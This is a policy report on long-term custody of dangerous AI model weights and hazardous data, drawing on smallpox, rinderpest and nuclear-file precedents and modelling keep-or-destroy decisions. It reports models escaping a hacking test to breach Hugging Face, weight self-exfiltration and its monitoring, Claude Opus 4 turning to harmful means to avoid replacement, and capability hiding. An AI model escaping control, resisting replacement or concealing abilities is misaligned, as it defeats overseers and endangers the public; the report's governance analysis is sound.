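# Institutional custody of dangerous AI models and datasets: how long containment arrangements can last

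## What is held in custody and how custody fails

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and machine-learning tools, announced that an autonomous cyberattack had struck its systems. Days later OpenAI disclosed that its models had carried out the attack, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* reports that OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills with their guardrails off when the models escaped the isolated test environment and got into a database at Hugging Face, which hosts the answers to the test.

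OpenAI was withholding both of the versions involved from the public, much as other institutions hold smallpox stocks, fissile metal or weapons designs that someone has judged too dangerous to release and too valuable, or too hard, to destroy. In this report, an artefact is the dangerous thing itself, which may be a material, such as a virus stock, or information, such as a dataset or the contents of a weapons archive. Custody means keeping an artefact under control, with named responsibility for access, storage, checking and eventual disposal. The custodian is the institution that holds the artefact and answers for it. A company with a forgotten copy on an old disk possesses the artefact but does not have custody of it.

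### Weights in storage and weights in use

A current AI model is a very large mathematical function, and its weights are the numbers in it that are set by training. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) described weights as massive matrices that sit mostly in data centres and sometimes still on researchers' laptops. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes its weights as "multi-terabyte" in its February 2026 risk report. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run the model.

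In storage, the model file does nothing, and a person who opened it would see only numbers. To run the model, an operator loads the weights onto specialised chips. A program then turns a piece of text into numbers, multiplies them through the model's matrices and calculates a probability for each possible next fragment of text. It picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This produces only text. The model can act only when other software treats some of that text as commands, such as opening a web page or running a program, and feeds the results back to the model. It can then continue for many steps without a person choosing each one.

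A custodian of weights therefore has to control both the file and what the model does while it runs. The trouble in July arose while a model was running. Transformer treats a model copying its own weights to an outside server as a further, more extreme step. A virus stock can stay in a freezer for years between uses, but AI developers use the models they withhold every day, so much of the danger arises in ordinary operation.

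### What AI developers hold back

The largest group is frontier models, the most capable ones, that a developer has trained but not released. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August disclosed one of them, called "Model 2". Staff used it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and the company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release. Danger is therefore only one reason a model stays unreleased, and a model can end up in long-term custody without anyone having decided that it belongs there.

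Mills (2026) reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many employees of the two companies no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Her sources described models that were far more powerful than the public ones and that were difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt it, and that it had already delayed the training of a recent model to allow for more security work. Mills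 relies on more than two dozen unnamed people and does not say how many employees share the view. Anthropic's reply still matters for custody, because it concedes that a company must do much more to contain a dangerous model than decide not to release it.

Developers also hold versions of their models without the usual safeguards. Researchers who evaluate a model often use a "helpful-only" variant, which lacks the public product's guardrails. Outside partners also run some pre-release models without cyber safeguards, and Anthropic now sets requirements that they must meet first. In other cases the safeguard is a separate program that screens the model's inputs and outputs, and the weights can remain in custody while the model is on sale to the public. The security blog ai.rud.is (2026) points out that Anthropic's public Fable 5 and its invitation-only Mythos 5 had identical weights, and that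 Fable 5 came with broader blocking. Anyone who stole the public model's weights would therefore also have had the restricted model. OpenAI set a similar restriction within a single product in September, when it announced a broad release of its Astra model but limited the strongest cyber capabilities at first to trusted testers, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported.

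Custody of hazardous biological data is still largely a proposal. The developers of two biological models, ESM3 for proteins and Evo 2 for genomes, left certain viral data out of training, and both models then did worse on tasks involving such viruses. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) treats this as early evidence that the data affect what models can do. It proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, which rank pathogen data by how much they could add to dangerous AI capabilities. The lowest level, BDL-0, covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. The highest, BDL-4, covers data on variants of potentially pandemic viruses that are more dangerous than the known wild types. The scheme focuses on new data that are not yet generally available to AI developers. It would also bar researchers from exporting the raw weights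 of models trained on the most hazardous data, because some of the data's hazard carries over into the model.

The other material held in custody is unpublished findings, including the weaknesses in widely used cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December without giving their methods.

### How information differs from material

Most experience of long custody comes from materials, and only part of it carries over.

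| | Materials | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of copying | Fissile metal does not copy; a virus needs a laboratory to grow in | Anyone with access and enough storage can make an identical copy |
| Complete count | Possible in principle, by weighing or tallying | Possible only for the copies that the custodian knows about |
| Decay | Metal corrodes and virus stocks lose viability, at very different speeds | The content does not decay, but disks fail and software goes out of date |
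| Detecting theft | Something is usually missing afterwards | The original stays where it was; only logs and network traffic may show the theft |
| Confirming destruction | Witnesses can watch it and test what remains | Deleting one copy proves nothing about the others |

Fissile metal fits its column best. A virus stock falls between the two columns, because a thief could take a trace of it and grow more elsewhere, leaving every vial in place for the next count. Even with metal, a witness can confirm the destruction only of material the owner has declared.

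Information also varies, above all in size. A two-terabyte file takes about four and a half hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, and more than eighteen days at ten megabits per second. Anthropic limits the rate at which data can leave its sensitive systems because a slow theft gives defenders time to notice. Such limits do not protect the methods behind a model. Thiergart notes that an important algorithmic secret can consist of a few lines of code, which a person could write on a scrap of paper or remember.

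Counting models is already difficult. In its February report, Anthropic sorted its models into categories instead of listing each one, and grouped the many internal models it used for research and other narrow purposes. That is a sensible way to assess risk, since most of those models were weak, but an inspector could not use the categories to confirm that a particular set of weights was still in place.

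### Four ways in which custody ends badly

The failure people usually have in mind is escape, in which the artefact or a copy of it reaches someone outside the arrangement. For weights this is close to irreversible. A thief can remove the safety training, as Thiergart points out, and the developer can no longer control who runs the model or for what purpose. Unauthorised use without a copy is less serious, because the custodian can cut it off. In April 2026 Anthropic discovered that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key, which let them use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, then among the company's most capable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the route stayed open for several weeks, with Mythos Preview exposed for about two of them, and that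 Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning of it. Nobody took any weights, and the quick response is reassuring, but Anthropic discovered the access through an outside tip.

A model could also copy its own weights out of custody, which no physical material can do. Anthropic considered this possibility for Claude Opus 4.6 in February and judged that a model would need to take a small number of highly suspicious actions to start such a copy. The company thought its monitoring would more likely than not detect a failed attempt. That judgement depended partly on that model's limited abilities, so it may not hold for a stronger successor.

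Loss means that the custodian can no longer find, read or use an artefact, or no longer knows that it holds the artefact. A lost artefact can still cause harm, because a copy that its owner has forgotten on a laptop remains usable by whoever finds the laptop, and nobody is watching it in the meantime. If the institution then dissolves, the copy becomes an orphaned artefact, which still exists but for which no functioning institution takes responsibility. Loss also defeats the purpose of keeping the artefact, which may be to study an old model or to prepare defences against similar ones.

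Custody can fail through re-creation even if the custodian makes no mistake. Once someone else independently makes an equivalent artefact, guarding the original no longer contains the danger. Biological models offer a small example. Some of Bloomfield's co-authors trained Evo 2 further on sequences from viruses that infect humans and found that it became better at predicting unseen sequences of that kind. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that testers got ESM3 to reconstruct known hazardous proteins from partial prompts in a large fraction of attempts, although its developers had removed such sequences from the training data. Neither result amounts to a weapon, but both suggest that leaving data out of a model gives less protection when others can supply the data again or the model can infer what is missing.

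Finally, custody can fail even when security holds, through seizure or misuse by whoever controls the custodian. This may be a government, an owner or the management. Unlike an employee who passes weights to a foreign state, an executive who orders a reckless use of them causes no escape and sets off no alarm. Several employees told Mills that they feared their executives would put profit before safety. States can also apply pressure short of seizure. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) describes how the US Defense Department stopped using Claude early in 2026 and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. One custodian's refusal did not keep the state from finding another supplier of capable models. A custodian also cannot always see what a state does with a model. Anthropic's February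 report lists a version of Claude for national security work that refuses fewer requests and runs on secret and top-secret clouds. The company said that it did not then monitor how people used it.

Reducing one of these dangers can increase another. The clearest example is that keeping more copies makes total loss less likely but escape more likely. Suppose, with invented figures, that each copy of an artefact has a 5 per cent chance per year of loss and a 1 per cent chance of escape, that the copies fail independently, and that the custodian replaces any lost copy from a surviving one at the end of the year. With *n* copies, the yearly chance of losing all of them is 0.05ⁿ, and the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or roughly *n* per cent. Over thirty years, a single copy has a 79 per cent chance of disappearing and, if it lasts, a 26 per cent chance of having escaped. Keeping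 three copies lowers the chance of total loss to about 0.4 per cent and raises the chance of escape to about 60 per cent.

Real copies do not fail independently. A single bankruptcy can take all of them and a single stolen credential can open them all, so three copies held by one institution protect against loss less well than the formula suggests. The asymmetry between loss and escape remains, because a custodian can replace a lost copy but cannot recall an escaped one. When a model is in use, the number of copies may depend on demand rather than caution. In February, Anthropic was serving Opus 4.6 through its own service and three outside cloud platforms.

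### The order in which the parts have to be settled

The first decision is whether to keep the artefact, since the other steps are unnecessary if the custodian destroys it. The next is the custody period, or how long the arrangement is meant to last, because a store that is adequate for five years may be useless for fifty. The period affects how many copies there are, where they are stored and who can open them. Nobody can draw up an inventory until these details are clear, and an inspector has nothing to check against without one. The custodian can then estimate the cost and look for funding.

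Law comes next because the custodian needs a legal right to hold the artefact and refuse it to others, and whoever has promised to pay must be legally bound to do so. The successor, the institution that takes over when the custodian closes or loses its mandate, comes after money and law because it has to inherit both the funds and the legal authority. Protection in conflict comes last because a war can remove the custodian, the successor and the law that binds them at the same time. In practice, institutions often start partway through this sequence, with a locked room or an encrypted disk, and discover the earlier questions later.

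Anthropic has settled the first two parts for many of its own models. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it committed to keeping the weights of every publicly released model, and of every model in significant internal use from then on, for at least the lifetime of the company. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, that model, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the full retirement process that came with this policy. Model 2 seems to qualify for preservation too, because it is heavily used internally. The commitment can lapse when the company ends, and the weights would then need a new custodian, but the commitment doesn't name one.

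## Deciding whether to keep or destroy

The longest-running decision of this kind concerns smallpox. In May 1980 the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of World Health Organization (WHO) member states, declared the disease eradicated. Laboratories still held frozen stocks of variola, the virus that causes it, and the member states have disagreed ever since about whether to destroy them.

### The smallpox deadlines

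Almost all the laboratories that held smallpox virus in 1975 gave it up within a decade. *Smallpox, Monkeypox and Other Human Orthopoxvirus Infections* counts 75 laboratories with the virus in 1975 and only two by 1984: the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and a state institute in Moscow. The others had destroyed their samples or sent them to one of those two, according to Scientific American's *World Health Organization to Decide Fate of Smallpox Stocks*. Russia moved its collection in 1994 to VECTOR, a state research centre near Novosibirsk. The Institute of Medicine's *Assessment of Future Scientific Needs for Live Variola Virus* (1999) put the two collections at about 450 samples in Atlanta and 120 at VECTOR. The other laboratories probably acted quickly partly because they lost little by giving up their stocks while someone else still had the virus, a reassurance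 the last two custodians did not have.

In March 1986 WHO's expert committee on orthopoxviruses, the group of viruses that includes variola, proposed destroying those stocks as well. Scientists would first copy the virus's genes into bacteria, in a form that could not produce a virus, so that researchers could still study them. WHO set a deadline of the end of 1993. Before then, virologists debated destruction at a congress in Glasgow and in a pair of articles in *Science*. Brian Mahy, who ran the viral diseases division at CDC, one of the two custodians, argued for it. BioWorld reported that he and his co-authors feared political uncertainty in the former Soviet Union could give terrorists access to the virus. Bernard Moss of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases co-wrote the reply, which rejected the terrorism argument. Neither stock had been destroyed when the deadline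 passed.

The committee voted unanimously for destruction in 1994, and all but two of its members chose June 1996 as the date. The United States supported the committee at first. The Assembly moved the date to June 1999 and required member states to confirm the decision that May before anyone carried it out. By January 1999 the committee was split. Five of its nine members voted for immediate destruction, two for destruction after a five-year review and two for keeping the virus indefinitely.

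In May 1999 the World Health Assembly authorised the custodians to keep the variola virus for further research until 2002 at the latest. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2001) explains why that limit failed. In 2001 scientists managed to infect monkeys with variola, but only with very high doses, and the disease ran much faster than in people. A new Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research concluded that researchers would not finish refining this animal model, or developing antiviral drugs, by the end of 2002. While discussing the model, the committee also identified further studies that needed live virus. In May 2002 the Assembly authorised "further, temporary, retention". Its resolution, *Smallpox eradication* (2002), gives no end date and says only that a new date should be set when research results allow consensus.

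Member states have not agreed on a date since. They reaffirmed in 2011 that the custodians should destroy the stocks, and they returned to the question in 2016 and 2019. The National Academies' *Future State of Smallpox Medical Countermeasures* (2024) attributes the long deferral partly to the argument that scientists still needed live virus to develop defences. According to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, the 2024 Assembly endorsed keeping the stocks for smallpox preparedness and for work on the related disease mpox. WHO's *Progress reports* (2025) reports only that member states noted that the research had helped in mpox emergencies and should continue. The next review is due by 2029, 36 years after the first deadline.

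### What each side argues

The countries that had most recently lived with smallpox feared its return most, and many of them pressed for early destruction. A release could endanger people everywhere, though the research takes place in only two countries. Hammond (2007), in *Should the US and Russia destroy their stocks of smallpox virus?*, called destruction an overdue step for public health and security. *Remaining Questions about Clinical Variola Major* adds that once the official stocks are gone, any new case must result from a deliberate act. It also argues that rogue states or terrorists might justify their own arsenals by pointing to the American and Russian stocks. But a forgotten sample could also cause a new case by accident, and in 2014 old vials of live virus turned up in a US facility outside the two repositories.

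Supporters of retention reply that the official stocks are only part of the danger. In 1995 civilian advisers to the US health and defence departments endorsed eventual destruction but recommended waiting, because someone might use unregistered stocks as a weapon. Defending against such an attack requires drugs and vaccines that work against variola. Related viruses are an imperfect substitute in testing. WHO's 2001 report describes compounds that inhibited one or more orthopoxviruses but not necessarily variola. Weinstein (2011), in *Should Remaining Stockpiles of Smallpox Virus (Variola) Be Destroyed?*, adds that scientists were only beginning to understand how variola alters the human immune response. He also argues that scientists could already re-create a smallpox-like virus, so destroying the stocks would achieve less.

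The research helped produce tecovirimat, the first smallpox drug approved by US regulators, in July 2018. That success made keeping the virus much harder to defend in 2019 than it had been in 1999. In September 2018, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019), most of the advisory committee saw no need for live virus in vaccine development beyond the studies already under way, and members were divided over whether diagnostic tests required it. A majority still wanted it for developing antiviral drugs, especially a second drug that worked differently from tecovirimat. The mpox outbreaks since 2022 have given the research a new use, although the committee advised in November 2024 that work on rapid tests should involve as little live variola as possible.

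### How the temporary arrangement became open-ended

Each new decision changed what would happen if the member states failed to agree. Under the 1999 resolution, permission to keep the virus ran out in 2002 unless the Assembly renewed it. Under the 2002 resolution, permission continues until there is consensus on a date for destroying it, so those who want to keep the virus only have to withhold their agreement. The Assembly could still have set a fixed term, and Grant reported in *WHO punts on smallpox* that the US government wanted to keep the stocks for another five years, but the Assembly did not go back to permission that expired automatically.

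The purpose of the research also kept changing. The animal model led to more studies, and the first drug led to a request for a second. In November 2024 the committee counted two approved drugs, noted that resistance to tecovirimat had appeared in rare cases where patients needed long treatment, and recommended work on more drugs. Each request was reasonable, but together they left the research without an endpoint.

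The two repositories also help define the need that justifies their custody, because they propose the studies that the committee reviews. The People's Health Movement complained in its *Statement on Agenda Item 10.2 (D)* that the number of approved projects was increasing even though a major review in 2011 had found the programme close to its end. The committee was still assessing ten projects in 2018.

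The American advisers of 1995 suggested a stricter rule. They wanted a short, focused research programme. If the government could not give it enough priority to finish within three to five years, they would take this as a sign that nobody needed the research or the stocks. In its 2002 resolution, the Assembly asked for research to be "time-limited" but set no consequence for running late.

WHO would set any destruction date, but both governments that hold the virus would also have to cooperate. One of them, the United States, completed its withdrawal from WHO on 22 January 2026, according to CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026). In a March letter, a group of U.S. senators (2026) warned that the country had lost its say in decisions about the stocks, although WHO inspectors still visited the Atlanta repository that spring.

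### Rinderpest

Rinderpest, a viral disease of cattle, is the only other infectious disease people have eradicated. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Organisation for Animal Health declared it gone in 2011. They asked every holder of the virus to destroy its stocks or move them to an approved facility, and put research on the virus under international control. Guillaume Fournié and colleagues then surveyed 150 countries and reported in 2013 that 44 laboratories in 35 countries still held some form of the virus, including weakened vaccine strains.

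Each holder could give up its own stock, so the two organisations did not need worldwide agreement on a single date. In 2019 the Pirbright Institute in Britain, which had one of the largest collections, destroyed its remaining archive after sequencing the strains in it. Other countries have also destroyed or transferred material. Approved facilities still hold virus and vaccine stocks, including vaccine reserves in Ethiopia and Japan in case the disease returns.

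Progress on rinderpest resembles the first stage of the smallpox programme, when dozens of laboratories gave up their samples. The approved facilities have not yet had to give up the last stock, which is the step where the smallpox programme stopped. Rinderpest is also an easier case, because it does not infect people and a vaccine made from a weakened strain already works well. Even so, Pirbright's decision shows that a custodian can, without waiting for the others, reduce the number of places from which an artefact could escape, provided that it first extracts the information it wants to keep.

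Scientists can sequence a virus and then destroy it, which preserves a description without the virus, at least until someone can build the virus from that description. This approach does not transfer well to AI because a model's weights are already information. A developer could delete the weights and keep test results, transcripts and research notes, but anyone who wanted to study the model further would need the weights.

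### Preserving AI models

Anthropic gave four reasons for its November 2025 promise to preserve model weights. The first was that some models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement. In fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 preferred to argue for its survival by ethical means but turned to harmful ones when it had no other option. The second and third were that some users value particular models and that researchers can learn by comparing old models with new ones. The fourth, which the company called the most speculative, was that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

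Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retirement and to store the record with the weights. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6's responses were broadly neutral about its retirement but included a request for more support for users who had grown attached to it. Besides storing Claude Opus 3's weights, the company has kept the model available to paying users since retiring it, and to developers on request, though it has not promised to do the same for other models.

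Anthropic described the promise as a cheap first step that avoids "irreversibly closing any doors". It announced no exception for a model that turned out to be dangerous. In *On model weight preservation*, Olle Häggström objects to this omission. He accepts that the four reasons together make a considerable case, but he rejects the first, arguing that if people have to adopt a policy to avoid provoking an AI, they should not have built it.

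His main argument starts from the premise that testing can miss a model's abilities. A capable model may hide them, and users have often discovered new ones months after a release. Häggström imagines that Anthropic deploys a model and then finds that it is extremely dangerous, perhaps because it can help design biological weapons or improve itself. Anthropic would have to shut it down quickly. If the company kept the weights, an outsider could steal them, or the model or a related one could copy them out. He concludes that Anthropic should break its promise in that situation, and that it should not have made the promise if such a situation is plausible. About a year later, employees of Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that their companies' strongest internal models might be impossible to contain. The promise would cover any such model in heavy internal use at Anthropic.

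Bradford Saad, in *Model weight preservation*, finds the objection fairly compelling. He considers the reply that an unbreakable promise might help people bargain with an AI whose goals conflict with theirs, but he doubts that anyone would believe such a promise and expects one with safety exceptions to be more credible. This seems right, since few people would expect a company to keep a model that it thought might kill millions. But the exception removes part of the promise's purpose, because Anthropic would be most likely to delete the model it would most want to reassure, a dangerous one that resists shutdown.

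Saad doubts that a promise to store weights would reassure a model. He compares it to a promise that someone will keep your DNA after your death and use it to create other people, who would not be you. Weights differ from DNA because they contain most of a model's psychology, but Saad thinks the comparison holds, because a double with your mind and genes living in a distant galaxy would not make you survive your own death. If there is a being whose survival matters, it might be the copy running on particular hardware or the sequence of steps within one conversation, and storing the weights would preserve neither. A capable model could follow the same reasoning and take no comfort from the promise. Saad still supports preservation, mainly because it sets a precedent for treating AI systems cooperatively and for avoiding irreversible acts.

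A reader's comment under Häggström's essay suggests a middle course. The developer would move a dangerous model to a high-security facility with no network connection, let safety researchers study it there, and set a date for permanent deletion. This would preserve the research value that Häggström acknowledges while limiting how long the model could be stolen. It also closely resembles what the World Health Assembly authorised in 1999. To avoid the same result, the developer would have to write down the research questions at the start and make deletion automatic unless someone approves an extension. That person should be neither a researcher who wants more time nor an executive who hopes to use the model.

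### Putting numbers on the choice

A custodian can compare the yearly value of keeping an artefact with the yearly chance of escape multiplied by the harm that an escape would cause. Keeping it for another year makes sense if

*V* > *p* × *H*

where *V* is the value after the costs of custody, *p* the chance of escape and *H* the harm. *H* should include only the harm that destroying the artefact would prevent. If other people already have something equivalent, an escape adds less.

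The figures below are illustrative. Suppose a withheld model is worth $10 million a year to researchers, has a 0.5 per cent chance of escaping each year, and would cause $20 billion of harm if it escaped. The expected harm is $100 million a year, ten times the model's value, so the custodian should delete it. The table changes one estimate at a time.

| Estimate changed | Yearly value | Expected yearly harm | Better choice |
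|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | $100 million | Destroy |
| Value falls to $5 million | $5 million | $100 million | Destroy |
| Value rises to $20 million | $20 million | $100 million | Destroy |
| Chance of escape falls to 0.2% | $10 million | $40 million | Destroy |
| Chance of escape rises to 1% | $10 million | $200 million | Destroy |
| Harm falls to $1 billion | $10 million | $5 million | Keep |
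| Harm rises to $1 trillion | $10 million | $5 billion | Destroy |

Only the estimate of harm changes the answer. The break-even point is $2 billion, and reasonable people could put the harm from a powerful model far above or below that. The other two estimates matter less because the example gives them narrow ranges. A custodian with no good record of attempted thefts might not know the chance of escape to within a factor of a hundred, and that uncertainty would matter as much as the uncertainty about harm.

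The cost of storage barely affects the decision, because it is too low to give a developer a financial reason to delete anything. Saad asked three chatbots to estimate the cost of storing one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5's weights, and each put it at less than $100 a year. These are rough guesses, and they leave out the cost of serious security.

The result depends more on whose value and whose harm are counted. The company gets most of the research and commercial value of a model, while an escape would mostly hurt other people. If the company counted only a tenth of the $20 billion as its own loss, keeping the model would exactly break even, and the company could see no reason to delete it. The countries that wanted to destroy variola had a similar complaint about the two that kept it.

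The simple comparison also leaves out what the custodian might learn. Suppose the $20 billion is an average, with a 90 per cent chance that the harm is actually $1 billion and a 10 per cent chance that it is $191 billion, and that one year of study would show which. During that year the custodian bears an expected net loss of $90 million. If the harm is small, it can keep the model for another thirty years and gain $5 million a year, or $150 million in total. If the harm is large, it deletes the model. With a 90 per cent chance of the smaller harm, the expected later gain is $135 million, so studying the model first is worth $45 million more than deleting it immediately.

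A second year of study would turn that advantage into a $45 million loss. On these figures, temporary retention is the best choice only if the custodian keeps to the timetable, and each extension costs another $90 million. A real custodian would not have such exact numbers, but before the study starts it could still write down what it expects to learn, how long that should take and which result would lead to deletion.

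### Confirming that information is gone

Everything so far assumes that a custodian who chooses destruction can carry it out and prove it. With biological material, witnesses can provide much of the proof. In January 2014, South Africa destroyed its cloned fragments of variola DNA in front of WHO biosafety staff, a member of the advisory committee and other witnesses, following a certification procedure from 1994. The witnesses could confirm that those particular samples no longer existed.

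The Tinner case in Switzerland shows that a witness can confirm much less about the destruction of information than about the destruction of physical material. Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco were engineers who had worked with the nuclear smuggling network of the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan. Swiss investigators seized many files from them, including designs for nuclear weapons. In November 2007 the Swiss government ordered the files destroyed. Officials destroyed them over the following months under the supervision of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and the government announced the destruction in May 2008.

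In 2009 the Swiss government disclosed that more copies of the files had turned up in the federal prosecutors' archives. That June it decided to destroy about a hundred pages on weapons design and keep the rest for the time being. The copies could have survived without anyone hiding them, since investigators routinely copy evidence. The IAEA's inspectors could confirm the destruction of the papers they were shown, but not of copies that nobody had declared. The Tinners had also stored designs electronically and dealt with partners in several countries, so even a perfect search of Swiss offices would have left doubts about whether other copies existed.

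The files were also evidence in a criminal investigation of the Tinners, and a Swiss parliamentary oversight committee criticised the government's decision to destroy them. The same conflict could arise over an AI model that had caused serious harm, because the court, the regulator and the victims might want the weights preserved while the security services wanted them deleted.

A developer that decided to delete a model would have to find many more kinds of copy than the Swiss did. The weights may be on the servers that run the model, in backups and with outside cloud companies. Developers also save checkpoints, which are copies of a model at successive stages of training, and a late checkpoint may be almost as capable as the finished model. Researchers make altered versions for their experiments. Ordinary deletion often removes only the computer's record of where a file is, and the data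 stay on the disk until something overwrites them. An inspector could watch a company destroy thousands of disks and still not know whether an employee had kept another. The inspector also could not rely on the company's self-interest, because a secret copy would be cheap to keep and might be worth a great deal.

Encryption can make deletion easier to verify if the developer plans for it early. If every stored copy is encrypted and the only keys are inside a few secure devices, destroying those devices makes all the copies unreadable, including any that people have forgotten. The inspector then has to check a few devices instead of every disk. But the weights must be decrypted for the model to run, and if someone copies them then, that copy will still be readable after the keys are destroyed. A developer that wants to be able to prove deletion later therefore has to control and record copying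 from the first day of training, before it knows whether the model will be dangerous.

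## How long until others can re-create it

Custody of a dangerous model or dataset, like even a confirmed deletion, contains the danger only until someone else can make the same thing. Other people's progress therefore limits how long custody is useful, however long the custodian chooses to continue it.

### What horsepox changed

In January 2018, Ryan Noyce and David Evans of the University of Alberta and Seth Lederman of Tonix Pharmaceuticals reported in *PLOS ONE* that they had built horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox is related to variola, the smallpox virus, and the team wanted it as a possible vaccine. The work reportedly cost about $100,000.

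Variola's genome had been public since the 1990s, and some scientists had long argued that someone could rebuild the virus from it. Before this result, nobody had publicly done so with a virus of the same family. Those who wanted to destroy the stocks in Atlanta and at VECTOR could now say that researchers would lose little, since they could rebuild the virus if they needed it. Supporters of keeping the stocks could cite the result in support of Weinstein's argument that destroying them would achieve less. Neither side could still claim that controlling the two repositories was enough to control the virus.

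The repositories still matter because someone who stole a vial would need much less skill than someone who started from a sequence. Evans's group had long experience with poxviruses, and re-creation becomes possible first for a few expert laboratories and only later, if ever, for everyone else. In the meantime, containment depends partly on the companies that sell synthetic DNA, which neither repository controls.

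### How far open-weight models trail

For a withheld AI model, the most important date is when someone publishes an equivalent as an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. A rival company that builds an equivalent may still guard it and cut off users who abuse it, but nobody can do that with published weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that a developer cannot recall them. People also commonly remove the safeguards from open-weight models. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", meaning altered so that they stop refusing requests.

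Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by taking an open-weight model's test score, finding the first closed model that scored as high, and counting the months between the two releases. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index, matching GPT-5.4, which was released 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had already scored 60, so the 3.4-month lag did not mean that an open-weight model would reach Fable 5's level in another 3.4 months.

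Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models lagged the frontier by three months on average. By May 2026 it had raised its estimate to four months for the period since January. The lag in cyber capabilities seems to be longer. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. The British government's AI institute had estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not, so the private figure is probably the better guide to an unusual ability that nobody has trained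 for.

All these estimates measure the lag from a closed model's release. A developer has a model for some time before releasing it, and outsiders cannot train their own models on a withheld model's answers, so a withheld model may stay unique for longer than the estimates suggest. The lag also depends on what a few companies choose to publish. If Z.ai and its competitors stopped releasing weights, the public would wait longer for an equivalent, although engineers at those companies could build one just as soon.

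### What holding back one model buys

Suppose outsiders will publish an equivalent *L* months after a developer finishes a model. Withholding the model then delays public access by at most *L* months if nothing leaks. If a thief takes the weights after *t* months and publishes them, outsiders get the capability *L* − *t* months early.

The harm from a theft therefore shrinks as the model ages. If the lag is six months and each month of early access would cause $1 billion of harm, a theft on the first day would cause $6 billion of harm, a theft after five months $1 billion, and a theft after seven months none. The custodian should spend most on security at the start, when the model is also in heaviest use. For the same reason, a model that is too dangerous to keep in its first month may be safe to keep in its seventh. Once others can re-create the model, a promise to preserve the weights for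 decades serves research or the model's own possible interests and does little to contain its abilities.

This reasoning assumes that the outside model is equivalent to the original. A model with a similar average score may still lack the ability that led the developer to withhold the original, so the developer would have to test for that ability before relaxing security around the original.

Leaked techniques shorten the lag even when no one steals a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a July report from the research organisation RAND, gives two growth rates. Better methods halved the computing needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is roughly a threefold gain each year. Leading developers have also increased the computing they use for training about fivefold a year. Multiplying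 the two gives a rough estimate of fifteenfold yearly growth in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for the efficiency of the methods.

If outsiders grow at the same rate, a six-month lag means that they still need √15, or about 3.9, times their present effective compute. Suppose that they learn a technique that halves the computing they need. They then need only 1.9 times as much, which takes them 2.9 months. More generally, a technique that divides the computing needed by *k* saves

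12 × ln *k* / ln 15 months

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table shows how many months of the original lag remain.

| Lag without a leak | Leak divides computing by 1.5 | By 2 | By 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.2 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 6 months | 4.2 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| 10 months | 8.2 | 6.9 | 5.1 |

The calculation assumes that outsiders can use the technique immediately and did not already have it. The result also depends on how fast they are growing. A technique that halves the computing needed would save about eight months for an outsider who cannot buy more chips and relies on better methods alone. If efficiency now improves sixfold a year instead of threefold, the same technique would save a fast-growing outsider only about two and a half months, because that outsider would soon have caught up anyway.

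### Why know-how is harder to contain than weights

A developer can keep weights on a few guarded servers and forbid anyone to put them on a laptop, but it cannot confine what its researchers know in the same way. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define algorithmic insights as the techniques and design knowledge that materially improve AI systems, and say these exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads. Some are large engineering systems that would be difficult to steal, while others fit into a few sentences. Participants in RAND's workshop said that even the idea behind the transformer, the design used in most current language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

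Outsiders can sometimes work out a technique without a leak. Once a company sells a model that visibly reasons before it answers, competitors know the approach works and can look for their own way to do it. Someone who steals a model's weights may also be able to infer some of the methods used to make it.

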